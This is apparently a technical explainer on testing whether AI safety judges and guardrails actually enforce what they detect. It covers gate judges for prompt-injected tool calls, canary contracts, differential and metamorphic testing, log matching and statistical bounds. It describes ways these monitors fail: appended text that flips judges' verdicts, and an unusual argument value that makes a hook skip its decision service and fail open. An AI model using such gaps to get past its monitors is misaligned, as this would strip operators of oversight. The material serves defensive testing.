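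Knowing where an instruction came from can make a judge much better at recognising unauthorised tool calls. The researchers built 123 pairs of tool calls that were identical except for whether the instruction came from the user or from a tool's output. A judge that saw only the calls would have to guess which was unauthorised. When also given the source, a judge with seven billion parameters rated the unauthorised call as riskier in 97% of pairs, but one with three billion did so in only 56%. The pipeline should therefore tell the judge where each instruction came from, and the judge must be capable enough to use that information.

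Small miss rates also add up over a long task. If an agent attempts ten harmful actions and the judge has an independent 5% chance of missing each one, at least one gets through 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

### How blocking changes what the agent does next

These calculations treat the agent's proposals as fixed, but an agent may try something else after a refusal. *What Can Be Enforced?* describes two imaginary agents that behave identically without a gate and receive identical scores from the judge. After a refusal, one gives up and the other proposes a new harmful action. The gate must block the second agent more times to keep it safe, but recordings of the two agents without a gate would not show this difference.

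The researchers therefore ran a real agent through 949 tasks with and without a gate. The three-billion-parameter judge reduced successful attacks from 45 to four, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. The larger judge blocked only 12% of calls and hardly affected the completion rate, but 30 attacks still succeeded, and the drop from 45 could be due to chance.

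In a separate comparison on 389 matched tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the smaller judge's gate, and five succeeded only with it. For the larger judge, the counts were 29 and 22. The study attributes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate to the agent's reaction to being blocked. Some may instead be due to ordinary variation between runs, especially with the larger judge, where the two counts are close.

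Applying a gate's threshold to old logs shows which calls the gate would have refused, but not how those refusals would have changed what the agent tried next or how many of its tasks it finished.

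## How to test whether detection and enforcement diverge

Detection and enforcement can diverge even when they share a decision function. A developer can write a branch that sends the wrong text, or an application can ignore a policy engine's decision. To find such faults, a tester has to follow an item from the detector to whatever the user or tool receives.

### Canary contracts

Liao confirmed the 18 failures in open-source frameworks with tests called canary contracts. Each one has five parts:

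1. A version pair. The tester runs the same test on two versions of the software. In place of Liao's versions from before and after a repair, an operator can use the current version and a planned upgrade.
2. An intended boundary. The tester writes down why the check should cover this data, citing an existing test or the documentation, for example.
3. A canary on the changed surface only. The marker appears in the part of the data that the new version handles differently, and nowhere else. If it also appeared in an ordinary text field, an older check could catch it there and hide the fault.
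4. A visibility check, which establishes whether the monitor received and recognised the canary.
5. A decision check, which establishes whether the required action followed.

The canary's wording can be simple. Liao used markers such as a forbidden tool name, a fake credential or a string that matches a pattern. Where the tester places the canary matters more than its wording, and depends on the suspected fault. If two fields describe the same event, the tester makes them disagree and checks which one the monitor used. If a positive result may not lead to a block, the tester forces a positive result and checks whether the block occurs.

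Suppose the clinic wants to test a regex filter on its chatbot's replies before an upgrade. The clinic can replace the model with a stub, a small program that always gives the same reply, so that the test runs identically each time.

```
pattern = "CANARY-[0-9]{4}"
canary  = "CANARY-0000"

for version in [current, upgrade]:
  app = start(version, output_patterns = [pattern])

  app.model = always_reply("Your code is " + canary)
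  received  = app.ask("What is my code?")
  saw       = app.detector_log.last.is_match
  acted     = canary not in received.all_text

  app.model = always_reply("Your code is ready")
  clean     = app.ask("What is my code?").all_text
  harmless  = (clean == "Your code is ready")

  report(version, saw, acted, harmless)
```

The canary appears only in the reply, because a canary in the question might trigger a check on user input. "all_text" has to include every piece the application streamed, even if it later replaced the message. The last step, which is an addition to Liao's five parts, catches a version that passes the decision check by blocking everything.

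| Detector saw the canary | System acted | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The path works for this canary |
| Yes | No | Handoff failure |
| No | No | The canary never reached the detector, or the pattern is wrong |
| No | Yes | Another component blocked the reply |

In NeMo Guardrails, Liao's canary gave the second result before the repair and the first result after it. If a product doesn't expose its detector's record, the tester can still run the decision check but can't tell from a failure which component to repair.

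### What simpler tests missed

Liao compared full contracts with simpler tests on five of the cases: Invariant, NeMo Guardrails, CrewAI, Haystack and LangChain's stream redaction. All five passed ordinary functional tests, and a visibility check alone missed the faults in NeMo Guardrails and Haystack.

The simpler tests also could not confirm the repairs. A functional test that passes both before and after a repair is no evidence that the repair worked, and neither is a visibility check if the detector recognises the canary in both versions.

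Liao already knew about each fault when writing its test, so the comparison shows which faults each kind of check can expose, but not how many unknown faults an operator would find. A canary contract also requires someone to suspect a particular surface. Testers can look for less predictable faults by generating many inputs, but they need a way to recognise a wrong result without working out each correct answer by hand.

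### Differential testing

In differential testing, the tester sends the same inputs to two implementations that should behave alike and investigates every difference. For example, the clinic could send 1,000 replies through both its streaming and non-streaming interfaces and compare what the user receives.

*One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) applied this method to Oathpost, Shaw's system for checking agents' actions. Oathpost can intercept an action in the agent's own code, at a gateway to tool servers, at a network proxy or in a coding agent's hook. All four use the same decision service, so their results should match. Shaw used 186 cases from Oathpost's test suite and generated another 1,360, then compared the other three interception points with the one in the agent's code. In all 1,865 comparisons, the decision, the result of each rule and the audit record matched.

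Five of the generated cases produced no decision in the hook, so Shaw could not compare them. The hook checks a request's size before contacting the shared decision service, and an unusual but valid argument value in these cases caused an error in that check. The hook treated the error as an oversized request and never contacted the service, which was itself correct. In sessions that failed closed, the hook refused the call without recording a decision. In sessions that failed open, which is the default, it returned no verdict and only increased a counter of missing evidence. The call could then run if the coding agent's own permissions allowed it.

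Differential testing can also give a misleading impression of coverage. Of the 1,540 cases that the decision service could evaluate, the hook could not carry 1,188, or 77%, in the form that Shaw's tests used. Most of these gaps came from the way the tests drove the hook, not from the hook itself. Shaw listed each case with a reason and never counted it as agreement. Such gaps can matter in practice because if a request reaches Oathpost's decision service without a destination, a rule that limits destinations counts as "not applicable" and the call goes ahead. A list of approved destinations may therefore give no protection at a gateway that doesn't supply the request's destination.

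Comparing only the final decisions would have missed some faults. Shaw deliberately made the interception points drop a call's arguments before sending the request to the decision service. In 97 of 217 affected cases, the decision stayed the same because the policy did not depend on the missing arguments. Shaw detected the loss by comparing the request each interception point sent with the original call. Without that comparison, the fault would go unnoticed until someone wrote a rule that depended on one of those arguments.

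Two implementations can also share a mistake. Oathpost's decision service runs two policy engines and makes no decision if they disagree about which rules failed. Shaw tested this safeguard with mutation testing, making 350 small changes to the engines and the code they share. Of the 343 altered versions that loaded, 228 (66%) made the engines disagree and 86 (25%) passed every test, although some of those changes may have had no effect. In five versions, both engines used the same faulty code and agreed on a wrong answer. Only test cases with an expected answer written by a person exposed these five. Shaw designed the system, the tests and the faults, so the percentages may not apply to other products.

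### Property-based and metamorphic testing

Property-based testing needs only one implementation. The tester states a rule that should hold for every input, and software generates random inputs in search of a counterexample. For a redactor that replaces matches with labels, a single rule covers both leaked and excess characters:

```
for text, spans in random_examples():
  output = redact(text, spans)
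  assert remove_labels(output) == remove_spans(text, spans)
```

The redactor's output will contain an extra character if it leaves one digit of a phone number, and will be too short if it deletes a neighbouring word. The test examples should include emoji, accents, repeated numbers and adjacent matches.

Metamorphic testing runs the same system on two versions of an input that differ only in a way that should not affect the verdict, and checks that the verdict stays the same. At the clinic, adding a friendly greeting before a phone number should not change what the filter does. If the detector flags the number both times but the system redacts it only once, the fault is in the handoff from detection to redaction.

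Shaw isolated enforcement more directly by comparing Oathpost's observe and enforce modes. In observe mode, the system records its decision but lets every action proceed. Two user roles that are identical except for their mode should therefore receive the same decision, and differ only in whether the system stops a denied action. When Shaw made the interception points refuse calls they should have allowed, the comparison exposed all but two of the affected cases at each of the three points tested.

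Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, tested eight safety judges, which are detectors that label a model's reply as safe or unsafe. The researchers added a fixed piece of text before or after each of 600 replies and left the reply itself unchanged. They then measured how often a judge that had classified the original correctly changed its verdict:

flip rate = P(verdict changes | original verdict correct)

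A language model may also change its verdict when given the same input again. Zhou and colleagues measured this as a noise floor for each judge. The table gives the highest flip rate on harmful replies for any addition.

| Judge | Highest flip rate | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.9% | 0.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12.3% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% | 1.0% |
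| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3% | 1.5% |

GPT-4o-mini and Llama Guard 4 clearly responded to the added text. DeepSeek's flips could be noise, since its verdicts changed more often on identical inputs. Running a judge several times and taking the majority verdict reduces noise but doesn't correct a consistent error. For GPT-4o-mini, taking the majority of three runs lowered the flip rate only to 18.2%, while a different grading prompt lowered it to 1.7%.

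A metamorphic test depends on the assumption that the change should not affect the verdict. Some of the additions made a new claim about the reply, which a judge would arguably be right to consider. With additions that changed only the tone, the average flip rate was 2.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 1.7% for Llama Guard 4. These rates are several times the noise floor but much lower than the headline figures.

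According to *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), existing safety benchmarks have mostly tested whether guard models recognise openly harmful content, and have less often tested this kind of consistency. Testers don't have to invent every relation, since *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a collection of 191 from earlier research on language software. The paper's own method uses the safety claims in a model's documentation to decide which prompts to test and whether the model should refuse them.

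### How Amazon tests Cedar

Amazon combines differential and property-based testing for Cedar, its policy language. The developers write the core components twice. One version is a short, readable model in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. The other is the production code, written in Rust for speed and about ten times as long. *How We Built Cedar* describes how the developers compare the two:

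1. Software generates a schema, which defines the kinds of users, resources and actions in an imaginary application.
2. It generates data that fit the schema, then policies and requests that refer to those data.
3. It sends the same inputs to the model and the production code and compares the outputs.
4. If the outputs differ, the developers work out which version is wrong and correct it.
5. The developers save a small set of useful inputs and run them again whenever the code changes.

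Cedar's developers prove statements about a model of Cedar, such as that it denies a request whenever any policy forbids it. Random tests provide evidence that the production code behaves as the model does.

By 2024, the proof work had found four bugs and random testing had found another 21, ten of them by comparing the model with the production code. One early feature returned the length of a text, but the model and the production code counted in different units, the same mismatch that makes redactors remove the wrong characters. The developers dropped the feature because it confused users. In another case, the production code was right and the model rejected a valid network address.

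Property-based tests found the other 11 bugs. Cedar's parser, which reads policies, has no Lean model to compare it with, so the developers generate a policy, convert it to text, parse the text and check that they get the same policy back. This exposed six bugs.

The choice of random inputs greatly affected how much the tests checked. If the software generated policies and requests independently, most policies would refer to things that don't exist, and the tests would mainly exercise error messages. Even with matching data, 35.5% of the conditions from one generator were just "true" or "false", so they tested very little. A new generator reduced that share to 9.7%. Neither a count of completed tests nor a measure of which lines of code had run would have revealed the problem.

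The paper also lists nine bugs that random testing missed. Three needed inputs that the generators did not produce or were very unlikely to produce, three involved malformed inputs that the generators never made, and three were in functions that the tests did not call. One of the nine could make Cedar's policy validator run forever. The developers found it while trying to prove that the validator always finishes.

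The tests now run at a much larger scale. The presentation *Lean* reports about 100 million comparisons a night, each taking five microseconds in the model and seven in the production code. AWS says it releases a new version of Cedar only when the model, proofs and differential tests are up to date. The tests don't cover what happens after Cedar makes its decision, so the clinic would still need a canary test for its own application.

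### Known denials and missing effects

Tests before release can't guarantee that a control works in the live system, where a policy may fail to load or a service may start in the wrong order. Toyoda and colleagues therefore begin each guardscope run with an action that the policy must deny. They start measuring only after the control blocks the action and the denial appears in the collected log. A program can be running before its policy is active, and actions during that gap would look like bypasses of the control.

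An operator can use the same procedure after every restart or upgrade. The clinic could have its agent try to delete a test file that the policy protects, and give the agent real work only after the refusal and its log entry appear. This test takes seconds and would catch a rule that never loaded, but one refusal is little evidence about other rules or routes.

Guardscope also compares each logged denial with its kernel sensor's records. If the sensor recorded the denied action, guardscope reports that the denial failed. The clinic could do an equivalent check by confirming that the test file still exists, or that a test mailbox received no email.

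A missing effect is evidence that an action was blocked only if the check could have detected that effect. The tester should first allow the action once and confirm that its trace appears, then deny it and look again. Before the second check, the tester should wait long enough for delayed effects, such as a queued email, to appear.

### Matching the logs

On live traffic, an operator can compare the detector's reports with the enforcement point's actions if both components record the same identifier for each item. In guardscope, each request carries its identifier and the control copies it into its own record, so Toyoda and colleagues can spot a record with an invented identifier. Some test actions never pass a control that could record an identifier, so each of these uses its own file or network address, which the researchers can recognise in the sensor's data.

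The operator then combines the records for each identifier with independent evidence of what happened.

| Detector's log | Enforcement log | What happened | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Block | Item stopped | Handled correctly |
| Flag | No entry | Item went through | Handoff failure |
| Flag | Block | Item went through | Handoff failure that the log conceals |
| No flag | Block | Item stopped | Unflagged action |
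| No entry | Block | Item stopped | Refusal without a detector result |
| No entry | No entry | Item went through | Item bypassed the check, or both logs lost it |

The comparison has to keep identifiers that appear in only one log. The usual database join keeps only matches, so it would discard the flags that never reached the enforcement point. Guardscope reports unmatched events of the kinds a control is supposed to inspect, and never treats them as noise. The operator should also allow time for late entries before counting them as missing, and number each retry or streamed piece so that a block on one attempt does not hide a failure on another. The logs need identifiers, rule names and times, but not the private text.

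### Replaying traffic after a change

Before changing a policy, an operator can run recorded requests through the old and new versions and list every item whose verdict or final output differs. Replacing the tools with stubs keeps the replay from resending old emails. If a clinic meant only to add appointment codes to its list of forbidden items, a phone number that now gets through is a fault, and so is a harmless message that the new version blocks. The recordings can contain private data, so the clinic would have to protect them as carefully as the originals.

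Amazon ran this kind of comparison on live traffic when it replaced the engine that authorises AWS requests, as Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues describe in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*. The engine makes about a billion decisions a second for more than 200 services. The new engine ran as a shadow, processing real requests while AWS still acted on the old engine's decisions. During 2023 the developers raised the share of requests they compared from 0.1% to 100%.

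The shadow tests exposed seven mismatches that earlier tests had missed. In one, the new engine ignored milliseconds in dates, which occasionally changed a decision. After eight versions, the two engines agreed on 10¹⁵ requests. Amazon then switched to the new engine, kept the old one running as a shadow for a month, and found no differences.

Agreement with an old system shows only that behaviour has not changed, so the comparison will miss any mistake that both versions make. In a chatbot pipeline, the tester also has to separate real changes from the detector's ordinary variation. Replaying the same recording twice through the old version gives a baseline for that variation, as in the tests by Zhou and colleagues.

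### Why overall agreement is misleading

Suppose an operator checks 10,000 requests. The detector flags 100, and the system acts on only 50 of those. It correctly leaves the 9,900 unflagged requests alone.

| | The system acts | The system does not act |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 50 | 50 |
| **Not flagged** | 0 | 9,900 |

In this example, detection and enforcement agree on 9,950 of the 10,000 requests, or 99.5%, even though half the flags have no effect. If enforcement were switched off, agreement would still be 99%. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance, is 0.66, which counts as "substantial" agreement on a widely used scale.

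The operator should instead report the handoff failure rate, 50 of 100, and the unflagged action rate, 0 of 9,900. With only 100 flags, the 95% confidence interval for the handoff failure rate runs from about 40% to 60%.

### What zero failures can establish

A test without any failures still leaves room for some. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

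upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Each flagged item counts as one trial when measuring the handoff failure rate. If the detector flags 1% of traffic, an operator needs about 30,000 ordinary requests to observe 300 flags. Canaries provide flagged items much faster, but they test only the handoff, not how often the detector misses real harm.

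The trials also have to be independent. Sending the same canary through the same route 300 times may amount to little more than one trial, because a handoff fault often affects every item or none. Spreading the 300 trials over 20 routes, with 15 on each, is more useful. A route that always fails would then be obvious, but a route with no failures in 15 trials could still fail up to 18% of the time.

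Even very large tests leave some uncertainty at Amazon's scale. If the 10¹⁵ matching requests were independent, the upper bound on the mismatch rate would be about three per 10¹⁵ requests. At a billion decisions a second, that rate would allow roughly one mismatch every four days.

The bound applies only to the versions, settings and kinds of data tested. If none of the 300 trials includes an image, a streamed reply or a tool call, they provide no evidence about those cases. An upgrade the next day may also invalidate the results for the cases that were tested. An operator should therefore publish the list of tested routes next to the number of trials.

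It also assumes that future inputs resemble the test inputs, which an attacker can prevent. In Shaw's experiment, all 88 cases from Oathpost's suite that the hook could carry gave the right result. If they had been a random sample of traffic, the upper bound would have been 3.3%. But an agent under an attacker's influence could put the unusual value into every call, so that the hook never consulted the decision service. For such attacks, an operator needs people or software to search for inputs that break the handoff. A search that finds nothing does not yield a failure rate, so the operator should report how long the search lasted and which routes it covered.
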